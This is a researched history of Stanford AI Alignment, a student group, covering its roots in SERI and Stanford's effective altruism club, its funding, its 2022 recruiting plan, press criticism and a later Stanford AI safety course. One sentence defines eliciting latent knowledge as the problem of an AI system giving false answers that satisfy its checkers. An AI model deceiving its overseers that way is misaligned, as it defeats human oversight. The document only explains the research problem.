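# Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA): the student group, its leaders and its alumni

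## Origins at Stanford, 2018 to spring 2022

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA, pronounced "sigh-uh") is a student group at Stanford University that prepares students for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It split off from the university's effective altruism club in spring 2022. On its EA Forum page, SAIA describes its mission as moving students into high-impact careers in AI safety, building a community on campus, and doing its own research.

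SAIA was part of a wave of campus AI safety groups. In a 2023 story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, the Washington Post reported that such groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses over the previous year and a half, many of them led by students paid by one foundation, Open Philanthropy. The foundation was funding field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people for a field rather than doing its research. It is hard to tell from outside whether this worked, but SAIA's organizers wrote down their plans beforehand, so the results can be compared with what they intended.

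"AI alignment" usually means making advanced AI systems do what people intend, but SAIA used the term more broadly. A copy of the group's introductory web page in Longterm Wiki's *What is AI Safety* describes a field concerned with how to make advanced AI benefit humanity and how to avoid catastrophic failures while building it. Gabriel Mukobi, the student who announced the group in a July 2022 post, used the term more broadly still, to include governance, strategy and any other work that directly reduces existential risk from AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

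### A freshman class on extinction

Interest in human extinction at Stanford predates SAIA, and AI was only part of it. Steve Luby, an epidemiologist and professor of medicine, wrote to Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change who was about to move to Stanford from Michigan, to ask if he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. The two had never met, but Edwards "immediately said, 'Yes,'" according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). They started developing the class in 2018, first taught it in spring 2019, and had about 100 students in its second year. The course, THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", covered nuclear war, climate change, plague (natural or engineered) and uncontrollable AI.

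Edwards had expected students who worried about AI to focus on surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He told the Post that some cared more about the possibility that AI would become as smart as people and destroy humanity. He was not persuaded, and in 2023 he still ranked climate change above rogue AI. When asked whether AI could seize all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", at least for 20 or 30 years. Luby seems to have found the arguments more persuasive, and rearranged the AI lessons to emphasize the imminent risks.

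### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

The class led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which Stanford launched on 15 May 2020. Luby and Edwards led it, and it was based at the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a long-established security policy center at the university. The Stanford Daily reported that SERI planned to start with a speaker series and $7,500 stipends for 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects. Scores of students applied. Their proposals dealt with nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change, so SERI was not yet mainly an AI program in 2020.

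By 2021 SERI was running a ten-week summer research program with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, several reading groups (including an introduction to AI safety) and an academic conference, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a charity recommendation for donors. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty, took part in the April 2021 conference. SERI MATS, a research-training program for AI alignment, began under SERI and later separated from it.

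Most of SERI's money came from Open Philanthropy. EA Forum's wiki entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. It also lists two smaller sums, $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $125,000 that it credits to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* records a first grant of $250,000 in December 2019, five months before SERI existed, for Luby and Edwards to expand student research and start a speaker series. A grant of $1.5 million over two years followed in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists its purposes as student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support.

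The $125,000 came from two donors who used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process to choose recipients, not from the fund itself. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $69,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and $56,000 from Jed McCaleb. The Long-Term Future Fund sent the $60,000 through a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and its *May 2021* (2021) lists the grant as general support.

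Open Philanthropy also funded activities related to SERI. It gave $210,000 for summer stipends in May 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and offered up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, to hand out at the conference. It later gave another $630,000, according to its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*. Together, these sums come to roughly $2.8 million, all but $185,000 of it from Open Philanthropy.

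### Who started SERI?

Accounts of who started SERI differ. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* says that Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a former president of the effective altruism club, and other club members "founded" it. The Post doesn't mention the students and reports that Open Philanthropy gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the initiative. Founders Pledge likewise traces SERI to the two professors' collaboration on their class.

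The best evidence is probably The Stanford Daily, whose reporter spoke to people on both sides within days of the launch. Its article describes an alliance of three university programs and the local effective altruism community. Luby recalled that the course had drawn surprising interest and then "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan, reached out to us", while Open Philanthropy approached them separately. The newspaper amended the article two days later to clarify that Jeyapragasan had helped design SERI with others and had not connected the professors to their funder.

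According to that account, the professors had the course, the grants and the titles, and the students did much of the designing. "Founded" overstates the club's role if it means the students did it alone. The page that makes the claim is also unfinished, with placeholder entries for people called "Alumni Name". The Post's version also has a problem, because most of the $1.5 million arrived eight months after the launch.

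SERI's own statements do not make clear how it began. The EA Forum entry, which cites SERI's mission statement, calls it a collaboration between faculty and students. SERI's message to donors, which Founders Pledge printed, presents Edwards and Luby as its leaders but does not discuss its origins. SERI seems not to have published a longer history.

SERI still exists. On 3 April 2026 it held a day-long symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*. Russell spoke first, and Luby represented SERI on the closing panel. Two sessions covered AI, one on geopolitics and one on large-scale effects on society, and others covered weapons of mass destruction, energy and biodefense. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists Luby and Edwards as SERI's co-directors.

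Student activity is harder to trace. The website of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has pages for a conference or symposium in every year from 2023 to 2026, but its menu lists undergraduate fellowships only for the summers of 2020 and 2021, and the only entry under courses is "Past Courses". The Luby Lab's page *Existential Risks* describes SERI's present aim as hosting and promoting scholarship. It names nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and extreme climate change among the risks, but does not name AI.

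### What the effective altruism club tried on AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and to do it. Stanford's EA club had supplied SERI with student organizers, and during the 2021–22 school year the club itself was also turning toward AI.

Most of what is public about that year comes from Mukobi's July 2022 post. The club invited more AI speakers to its open Monday dinners. It also held a party to binge Rob Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety, "one and a half" retreats on alignment, and an "ELK weekend". ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the open research problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would satisfy the people checking it. In the spring, the club ran a small weekly reading group on the technical track of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo of OpenAI.

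Emails to campus lists about an alignment speaker brought in many people the organizers had never met, and the club's core members asked for more. But the club's normal recruiting had missed these newcomers. A few had heard of its introductory EA fellowship and decided not to apply. They would come to dinner on a Monday night to hear about AI but would not sign up for a course in effective altruism, so effective altruism was possibly the wrong way to recruit them.

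Core members who did become convinced had no obvious next step. Mukobi described a big gap between having read enough to think AI was the most pressing problem and feeling able to do anything about it. A discussion group can get a student to the first point, but machine learning skills, a mentor and a first project have to come from elsewhere.

Some members had the opposite complaint, that Stanford EA sometimes felt as if it were only about AI alignment. This matters more in an EA club than it might elsewhere, because comparing causes is a large part of its purpose.

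It is unknown how common these reactions were. The post has no attendance figures or survey results, and Mukobi, who wrote it, was about to propose a new organization as the remedy. But the complaints reflect badly on the club Mukobi was helping to run, which is some reason to believe them.

### The split

In spring 2022 the organizers of Stanford EA decided to create a separate group for AI alignment. At first, the plan was for the new group to take over most of the existing AI activities, so that the EA club could concentrate on comparing causes and the AI group could approach students without what Mukobi called "the direct EA association". He argued that AI alignment work does not require an EA outlook, and that certain aspects of EA might put off students who would be good at the work. The organizers would still look for altruism and a sense of responsibility, because the same training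 could produce people who simply made AI more powerful.

The separation came before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of EA's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, so it was not an attempt to get away from that scandal. The two groups still overlapped in leadership. Mukobi's EA Forum profile lists him as co-president of both at the same time.

Mukobi, a computer science undergraduate who had arrived in 2018, came to AI from animal welfare. During a gap year in the pandemic, he promoted meat alternatives and wanted animal agriculture to end. He told the Post that when he first heard the theory that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford EA, and by 2022 the pace of AI progress had made the warnings seem better founded. His profile still lists animal welfare alongside AI safety, and mentions earlier work as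 an organizer of the Stanford Alt Protein Project. Stanford EA says its members incubated that project, so Mukobi had already worked in one offshoot of the club before starting another.

Sources describe Mukobi's role in starting SAIA differently. A 2024 version of his personal website uses the word "founded," while the Post wrote that he "helped organize" the group in the summer of 2022. In a post he wrote that summer, Mukobi attributed the decision to split to the Stanford EA organizers as a group, but added that he "wanted to go further" and build something much larger than a new label for old events. These accounts probably mean that several students agreed to the split and that Mukobi turned it into an organization with a written plan.

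Mukobi chose "alignment" over "safety" for the student group's name partly to avoid confusion with the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and to mark the group's concern with long-term and catastrophic risk. The center is a faculty research center in the School of Engineering, led by Clark Barrett, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer. Companies pay $50,000 to $300,000 a year for membership. Much of its work concerns proving or testing that systems such as self-driving cars, aircraft and surgical robots behave as they should, though its *Executive Overview* (2026) also includes the alignment of large language models.

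In July 2022 SAIA had no formal parent, and Mukobi wrote that the group would try to become a child organization of SERI, or even of the Center for AI Safety, to inherit some of their reputation and contacts. The Center does not seem to have adopted SAIA, since its 2026 overview lists SERI, but not SAIA, among its affiliated organizations. Mukobi was already on SERI's organizing team, and a year later the Post reported that SERI "sponsors a student group", one of the campus AI safety clubs. The sentence does not name SAIA, but it is unlikely from the rest of the story that the Post meant another group. No public document has turned up with the terms, so the sponsorship could have meant a budget or just a faculty signature on a registration form.

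## The July 2022 plan for recruiting and training students

On 2 July 2022 Mukobi published SAIA's plan, "The Tree of Life: Stanford AI Alignment Theory of Change". A theory of change explains how an organization's activities should lead to its goal. Mukobi rated his confidence as "moderate". Other groups had tried parts of the plan, mainly the reading group and some of the advising, and he called the rest "mostly educated guesses". In June 2023 he added a note that the group had diverged significantly from some of the plan.

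### The assumptions

Mukobi assumed that AI alignment lacked talent, that universities had many students who would suit the work, and that many of these students were doing something else because they had never come across the subject. EA clubs were a poor way to reach them, for the reasons that had led to the split. He also thought that many students who did care were held back because they lacked skills, confidence or a mentor, and that one-to-one meetings and public commitments among peers would get them to act.

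The talent shortage looks different now. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a large training program for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports a similar pattern in research, but also that organizations struggle to fill operations and field-building jobs. Mukobi also wanted students for operations, security and governance, and that part of the assumption has held up better. Neither source measures the shortage in 2022, so he may well have been right at the time.

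*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* offers some later evidence on the advising methods too. It calls one-to-one meetings "probably your most neglected tool" and traces several members' careers to them. The Georgia Tech group had less success with accountability groups, in which about 40 people worked through a demanding technical curriculum. Only two of them still work with the organization. The organizers blamed too little contact, so this is weaker evidence against the weekly in-person sessions that Mukobi had in mind.

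### What came from Georgia Tech and Harvard

Mukobi credited much of the design to Michael Chen of Effective Altruism at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies of the Harvard AI Safety Team, who had been testing similar plans.

The Georgia Tech club ran the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum for 33 people between February and April 2022. The organizers counted about 30 who had no previous involvement with the club and about 15 who planned to work in AI safety by the end. This is the best early support for Mukobi's view that many suitable students were out of reach of EA recruiting. But the club was less than a year old, so most students would have had no previous involvement with it anyway, and those who planned to work in AI safety may not have gone on to do so.

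Davies founded the Harvard group in spring 2022, according to The Harvard Crimson. It recruited very differently. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the organizers wrote individually to people they already knew were interested, and admitted those considering a career in alignment. About 15 active members met for dinner on Mondays, silently read research for roughly half the meeting, and then discussed it. They talked mostly about research and little about existential risk.

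Mukobi's plan combined Georgia Tech's open door with something like Harvard's committed core. One thing it did not copy was the silent reading.

### From information session to job

The plan has four phases, which Mukobi drew as the soil, roots, trunk and branches of a tree.

Under the plan, some recruits could come from Stanford EA's introductory fellowship, but most would come through campus email lists, clubs for AI, policy or entrepreneurship, research programs, and classes where a professor let an organizer speak for a few minutes. They would be invited to a one-hour session early in the term, with free food and books. Organizers would show a short introductory talk, lead a discussion, explain that the field needed more than programmers, and ask people to leave a name and email address if they wanted to join a reading group. Anyone who did not sign up would go no further, and the group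 would have spent perhaps a meal and a book on them.

Mukobi's draft invitation, whose wording he marked as a placeholder, told students that transformative AI could arrive in their lifetimes and that much evidence suggested it would be bad by default. This may have been the wrong opening, at least for researchers. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, reported being taken less seriously when starting with existential risk than when starting with a technical problem. However, *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organizers from 13 campus groups, reports near-unanimous agreement that advertising should mention catastrophic risk.

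Those who signed up would join a reading group on either technical alignment or governance, though students who had already read a lot could skip it. The organizers expected many participants to discover that they did not want to work in AI safety, and were content to let them go. But they wanted to keep promising students who might leave because they felt out of place, got bored or forgot the readings. So they would group people with similar backgrounds, send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and have each student post a question on the readings where the others could see it. Harvard uses a simpler method, which is to do the readings during sessions, and organizers who voted on it for the 13-group guide backed it by nine to two.

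Students who finished, wanted to continue and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members and enter the pipeline. The group would try to keep everyone from that point on, and Mukobi promised to "do everything we can to get you an impactful job in AI alignment". Each core member would follow a career track, such as research engineering or governance, and meet an organizer or outside professional every week, fortnight or month. The program would center on a weekly coworking session where members told one another their goals. Members would also have study groups for useful Stanford classes, and invitation-only retreats and workshops. They would start doing real work before they graduated, for example by running experiments, writing policy research or helping to run SAIA.

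Students would join the network when they left the pipeline for jobs, summer programs or independent research. Organizers would then mostly stop supporting them, but would ask them to return as mentors and guests and to pass on job openings.

### The staffing estimate

Mukobi admitted that this was a lot of work, and advised newer communities against trying it without an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers. He offered what he called a "very rough calculation" of what an organizer could do in ten hours a week:

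| Weekly activity | One organizer | Four organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading groups of eight | 2 groups, 4 hours, 16 readers | 8 groups, 16 hours, 64 readers |
| Half-hour meetings | 5 meetings, 2.5 hours, 5 core members | 20 meetings, 10 hours, 20 core members |
| Events | 1 event, 3.5 hours | 4 events, 14 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 40 hours |

The sum covers an ordinary week in the middle of term. It leaves out fundraising, training new facilitators, and the work before term, which Mukobi considered the most critical. That work was writing to mailing lists and professors, holding the information session, and sorting students into groups. The sum also assumes four organizers running four events a week. A student group hardly needs that many, and running two would free seven hours.

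Turnover is a harder problem. Organizers graduate, and the 13-group guide lists succession as a significant challenge. But core members stay for years if the plan works. With 64 readers in each of three terms, about 190 students would take part in a year. If only one in ten became core members, they would fill nearly all 20 places after the first year. The group would then have to find more mentors or hold meetings less often. Fortnightly meetings would double the places to 40 but halve the attention each student receives.

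The Harvard group, which expanded that autumn together with a sister group at MIT, provides a rough check on Mukobi's estimate. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes more than a dozen organizers who each worked over ten hours a week, several of them close to full time. They enrolled about 130 people in 13 introductory groups. At Mukobi's rate, twelve organizers working ten hours a week each would have supported 192 readers and 60 core members. The comparison is a little unfair because the Harvard and MIT organizers also opened an office and ran two retreats, but it suggests that his estimate was optimistic. Mukobi, whose own plan had assumed eight people per group, commented on the update that ten "feels like a lot" and wondered if it had driven people away.

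One commenter on the plan was concerned that recruiting others would slow down the students who were furthest along, since the organizers were presumably heading for careers in AI safety themselves. Mukobi replied that the organizers would also learn from leading discussions and working on research projects, and that some people willing to organize were not aiming at research. That is a fair answer for the reading groups, but a weaker one for booking rooms and ordering food, which he hoped new support organizations would take over.

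### Does the field need a few exceptional people?

Mukobi argued that training dozens of students a term was worthwhile even if a handful of brilliant researchers would do most of the useful work, because a group that meets more people will find more of them. He acknowledged that this assumes exceptional people wouldn't find the field on their own. He also argued that governance, operations and engineering need many good people, and that the field might have room for more people of every kind by the time a freshman graduated.

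The search argument is sound but incomplete, because helping talented students takes more time than finding them. The Georgia Tech organizers, writing four years later, recommend concentrating on a few highly motivated members rather than trying to reach many people. They also regret turning away several great applicants when they ran out of places. Their experience suggests advertising widely and then giving the most motivated members far more attention than the rest, whereas Mukobi estimates the same half hour for every core member.

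His four-year forecast was half right. The field grew, but a lack of senior mentors now limits how many newcomers it can use. Some later advice also rejects his time scale. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* urges organizers to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an impact within two or three years, on the view that powerful AI may arrive soon. By that standard, freshmen would have been a low priority for recruitment in 2022.

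### Could the training make AI more dangerous?

To reduce the risk that students would use their training to make AI more powerful, Mukobi proposed choosing safety-minded students before offering them training, and discussing the dangers of particular jobs in one-to-one meetings.

He then supposed that the filters failed completely and the group produced one capabilities researcher, who works on making AI systems more powerful, for every safety researcher. He thought this would still be worthwhile. Capabilities research already employed far more people, so one more would add little, and only a small fraction of the work was good enough to make artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) arrive sooner. Safety research was neglected and still had easy problems left.

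This defense works less well for the exceptional students Mukobi hoped to find than for average ones, because exceptional students are the most likely to do the small fraction of capabilities research that matters. Since he relied on rare talent when counting the benefits, he should have done the same when counting the harm, rather than using the average researcher. A better defense, which he did not make, is that many Stanford computer science students would have gone into capabilities work anyway, and the group does no extra harm by failing to change their minds.

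Evidence on where trainees go is limited. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. SAIA's share was probably lower, because MATS is highly selective and takes people much later in their training than a campus reading group does. The argument therefore depends heavily on the filters, which require student organizers to judge other students' motives correctly.

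### Keeping away from skeptical professors

Mukobi worried that a visible AI alignment group would get a bad reputation among academics who thought the subject was not worth working on. He proposed focusing on students and avoiding targeted outreach to such professors until the group had a more solid reputation. He made an exception for asking to speak briefly at the start of their classes, though this would seem to bring the group to their attention anyway.

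There was some reason for caution in 2022. Hobbhahn found post-docs and professors the most dismissive of the academics in those conversations, though the sample included only a handful of professors. But most of the academics were more open than expected, and technical explanations worked better than alarm. This suggests Mukobi could have changed the pitch and kept the professors.

Avoiding professors also had disadvantages. The plan relied on student research, including papers at mainstream machine learning conferences, to build the group's reputation, and professors are the obvious people to supervise that research. Organizers polled for the 13-group guide agreed by eight to three that most groups do too little faculty outreach. At Georgia Tech in 2025–26, meetings with about eight new professors led to several research projects, a free conference room and verbal commitments from at least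 six faculty members to contribute to a research center. Professors had probably become easier to persuade by then, so avoiding them was more defensible as a short delay than as a lasting rule.

### Missing the start of term

Another commenter pointed out that students who missed the reading group's start might find it hard to get involved later. Mukobi agreed and said this already happened with other Stanford clubs. He planned to advertise early, while students still read their emails, and to offer latecomers a place the following term. In the meantime, they could have one-to-one meetings, suggested reading and invitations to hear guest speakers. Someone who had read a little might join a group partway through.

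This is a good answer for Stanford, where terms last ten weeks, so the wait would be short. But the extra meetings would take up part of the same ten hours.

### How Mukobi proposed to measure success

The main measure of success was the number of students the group steered into impactful AI alignment work who would not have gone into it otherwise. Mukobi did not want to maximize this number alone, so he would also consider how skilled and effective the students were after graduating, how strong a community the group had built, and what others at Stanford, including AI professors, thought of the group.

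He set no target in the post, but he defended the cost by writing that funders should be glad to pay for even "a few talented people" entering the field each year. He also hoped that several students a year would graduate into well-paid positions at top alignment organizations.

Counting those graduates is fairly easy, but finding out what they would have done without SAIA is much harder. Mukobi did not propose a way to do it, such as asking students about their career plans before they joined and following up with similar students who never joined. The problem is clearest for the well-read students who could skip the reading group, some of whom, he wrote, would already have been planning to work on alignment. If one of them later took a job at an AI safety organization, SAIA could list them as a successful alumnus even if it had little effect on their career.

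## The first academic year and its critics, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists to advertise a for-credit, student-led seminar on AI safety. The Washington Post described the email in the story that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. Mukobi wrote that giving AI systems human values could create "an amazing world" without disease or poverty, but that failure could lead to "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". He offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction.

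The pitch was close to the draft in Mukobi's July plan, though the introduction was half as long. It mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Mukobi had said he would leave these out, and the plan was public. But few freshmen would have read it, and a student who saw only the email would not have known that the group came out of the EA club.

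Course credit was new. The plan had been to keep busy students from dropping out with reminders, snacks and a shared spreadsheet of questions, and credit is probably a better reason to do the reading. Neither the seminar's course number nor the name of any sponsoring professor seems to be public.

Mukobi sent another email in spring 2023, after Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause. Mukobi warned that progress in AI was leaving safety behind. "You don't get safety by default, you have to build it in", he wrote. In May, after Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to warn about AI, Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, so at least some of the interest that spring would have been there without SAIA.

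That spring SAIA also joined the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students for a weekend retreat in Berkeley, where researchers gave talks and answered students' questions. The Harvard and MIT groups had already held two retreats with 85 attendees in total, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. One of the two organizers was Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former Stanford EA president who had helped design SERI. Several participants said afterwards that they were significantly more likely to pursue alignment or related work.

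In a comment on the update, Mukobi wrote that the retreats sounded "more like mini-conferences" and asked if smaller, more selective ones would have let people get to know each other better. He still hoped to bring some of the two groups' success to Stanford. Attendance at the Berkeley weekend and its effect on anyone's plans are unknown. What people say at the end of a retreat is weak evidence about their careers.

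### What the discussion groups covered

By July 2023 SAIA had its own syllabus, "Intro to AI Alignment". Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, recommended it in a comment on the EA Forum under Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023). No copy has turned up, nor has a syllabus for the intermediate course that SAIA ran alongside the introductory one, so the weekly topics of both courses are unknown.

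The closest available guide is AGI Safety Fundamentals, the curriculum that the July plan made the default for technical groups. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds describes an early 2023 version that took about 30 hours over eight weeks, with readings, discussions and a project. Weeks 4 and 5 dealt with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. Week 4 covered breaking a hard task into parts small enough to check, and week 5 covered adversarial techniques, such as having AI systems look for flaws in each other's answers. Week 6 was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The default topic for week 7 was governance, but groups could instead study agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

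SAIA's version may have been quite different. The July plan had mentioned a possible custom curriculum for students who already did machine learning research, and a separate title suggests that the organizers made at least some changes.

### One hundred completions

The Post reported that 100 students had completed the introductory and intermediate discussions by July 2023. SAIA had begun the intermediate discussions by the time of Mukobi's spring email.

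Mukobi had estimated that four organizers could support 64 readers a term, or 128 over two rounds. A hundred completions out of 128 places would be very good for a program expected to lose many participants, but the comparison is loose because the estimate was for people starting the program, while the Post counted those who finished. A student who took both courses may also have been counted twice, and it is not clear how many organizers SAIA had. If it ran groups in all three terms, the plan would have allowed 192 readers, and 100 completions would be about half of that.

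Still, 100 is a lot for a new student club. About as many students took Luby and Edwards's class on human extinction in its second year, and that class had two professors and was part of the freshman curriculum. The Harvard and MIT groups enrolled more people in a single semester, but Mukobi remarked on their "high drop rate".

The plan's main measure of success was the number of students who went into alignment work because of SAIA, not the number of completions. Neither the Post nor Mukobi's note of 15 June 2023 on the group's departures from the plan included that figure. Mukobi wrote in the note that the first academic year was, in his opinion, "quite successful", and he invited readers to contact him for an update.

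Mukobi did not say which parts had changed. Some differences are visible from outside: the seminar carried credit, students who had finished it could take a second course, and SAIA had started a research program with outside mentors. It is harder to tell what happened to the weekly coworking sessions, which were supposed to be the center of the program for core members. They may have changed most, but this is a guess.

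### The Washington Post article

About three weeks after Mukobi's note, the Post published "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", by Nitasha Tiku. Stanford was its main example, and Mukobi was the student it followed most closely.

Readers in Lizka's thread disagreed about the article's tone. Nathan Young found it "pretty supportive". Jeff Kaufman thought it tried to get the facts right but leaned unsupportive. He objected that it called rogue AI "purely hypothetical" when the same is true of anything else that might wipe out humanity. Gertler replied for Open Philanthropy the day after the thread opened and thanked Tiku for letting the foundation respond to several points before publication.

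### Money for student organizers

The Post reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI. The foundation's new university fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, $14,500 toward health insurance, and up to $100,000 a year for their group's budget. The article presented the funding as a strategy to place young people in top companies, where they would push for change.

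Gertler accepted the half a billion as a fair total for the foundation's AI spending over eight years, if one treats its grants for effective altruism and existential risk as partly about AI. But less than 5% of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which means under $25 million. The $80,000 was for someone who took a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city, and most organizers received much less. As an example of a typical group budget, Gertler gave one American organizer's figures:

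| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 |
| Digital services such as Zoom | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,500 |

This is a good answer to the impression that campus clubs were very well funded, but a weaker guide to how spending changed over time. Most of the clubs were under two years old, so an average over eight years probably understates how much the foundation was spending on students by 2023. Gertler also gave no average for the stipends, and one organizer's budget may not be representative.

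The amounts also do not show whether money influenced students. Free tea and a paperback are unlikely to change anyone's career, but a paid year of organizing might, especially for a student choosing between that and a job. The Post did not say what SAIA received or whether Mukobi held the fellowship, so it would be wrong to assume he was earning $80,000.

### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction distracts from calls to fix harms that AI already causes, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, or models that scrape artists' work without paying for it. The article also mentioned that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others complained that hyping such fears will hold back the technology.

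Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, agreed that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response, but said that it and the larger risks both arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. The foundation had concentrated on the theoretical risks because others were neglecting them, as it had with pandemics before the coronavirus. Gertler compared the issue to climate change, saying that people who worry about large rises in sea level do not distract anyone from today's storms. Some guardrails might work for both kinds of harm.

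The common root is plausible for the mortgage algorithm, if its developers did not want it to discriminate. It does not fit the artists' complaint, because a model trained on scraped pictures is doing what its developers intended, and the artists object to that intention. The climate comparison is also somewhat weak, because cutting emissions is the main remedy for both storms and sea-level rise, whereas paying artists would do nothing to stop a rogue AI.

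Evidence could settle Gebru's separate claim about attention. At Stanford, it would help to know what SAIA's 100 students would otherwise have worked on. If most would have gone into ordinary software jobs, the group took little attention from AI ethics. Neither side offered data on this.

### Writing outside the universities

Edwards had noticed that online forums work somewhat like peer review, because authors revise their posts in response to comments. He found the writing "really readable", but told the Post that it lacked the precision of expert review, and described "a kind of alternate universe" that cut out the academic world. Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, said that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas.

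SAIA was vulnerable to this criticism. Mukobi had published the group's plan on a forum, its default curriculum came from an OpenAI employee, and the Post quoted his policy of avoiding targeted outreach to skeptical AI professors. But he wanted members to eventually publish at mainstream machine learning conferences.

Gertler's comment does not address this point, which was one of the stronger criticisms in the article. For examples of what the students and academics in the article were doing, Gertler recommends the websites of SERI and SAIA, SAIA's syllabus, the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, and talks from a 2022 conference. None of these is a peer-reviewed paper.

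### Ties to effective altruism

The Post also counted effective altruism among the movement's "reputational hazards", citing Bankman-Fried's fall and an old message by Nick Bostrom that surfaced in January 2023. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. In the message, he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized for the slur but, according to the Post, for little else.

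SAIA had been giving away copies of *Superintelligence*, but stopped after Mukobi read Bostrom's message. Mukobi called the message "sus" and considered it Bostrom's failure rather than the movement's. The group lost little by dropping the book, since other introductions were available and a free copy from a student club can easily look like an endorsement of the author.

On the broader charge, Luby said that nobody has to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns about AI. People can accept the arguments without accepting EA, as Luby himself does, but SAIA as an organization was less independent of it. Its parent was an EA club, and one of its co-presidents also led that club. When the Post's reporter told Mukobi that some people think the movement is cultish, he said he understood the concern.

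### A regular Stanford class

At the end of the article, Edwards said that a new postdoctoral fellow would lead a class on alignment in the computer science department the next semester. It would be "a regular Stanford class" rather than one taught by students or outside experts.

The fellow was almost certainly Max Lamparth, although the Post did not name him. According to Stanford University's page *Max Lamparth*, he finished a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in August 2023 and then held a fellowship at SERI, CISAC and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, where his advisers included Edwards and Luby. He first taught "Introduction to AI Safety" in spring 2024, somewhat later than Edwards had predicted, under the numbers CS 120 and STS 10. The course ran again as CS 120 in autumn 2024 and 2025.

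Stanford University (2025) published this schedule for the most recent of those terms:

| Week | Topics |
|---|---|
| 1 | What "safe AI" means; optional review of machine learning |
| 2 | Reward functions and human preferences; how to encode preferences in AI |
| 3 | Validating AI systems; the effect of training data |
| 4 | Present needs for AI safety; social-choice theory |
| 5 | AI and mental health; attacks on AI systems and systems with several agents |
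| 6 | Interpretability; formal methods and safe interaction with people |
| 7 | What intelligence is and whether it wants anything; jailbreaks |
| 8 | Evaluating AI systems; governance |
| 9 | Supervising advanced AI; a guest lecture by Deb Raji of UC Berkeley |

Like AGI Safety Fundamentals, the class covers interpretability, oversight and governance, but it gives far more attention to problems that AI already has. The course description lists fairness and the limits of data alongside adversarial attacks and future risks, which partly addresses Gebru's complaint. According to the description, white men in rich countries have written much of the literature on existential risk, especially on longtermism, and the instructors deliberately chose work from a broader range of scholars.

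The course also does more than the forums did to address Edwards's concern about expert review. Most readings are technical research papers. A final project counts for a third of the grade, and the quality of two peer reviews for a twelfth. Outside experts took part, but only as guests. The 2025 course had six guest sessions, including one by two people from OpenAI and one by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. The Stanford University (2024) schedule also had six, including one on technical AI governance by Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford.

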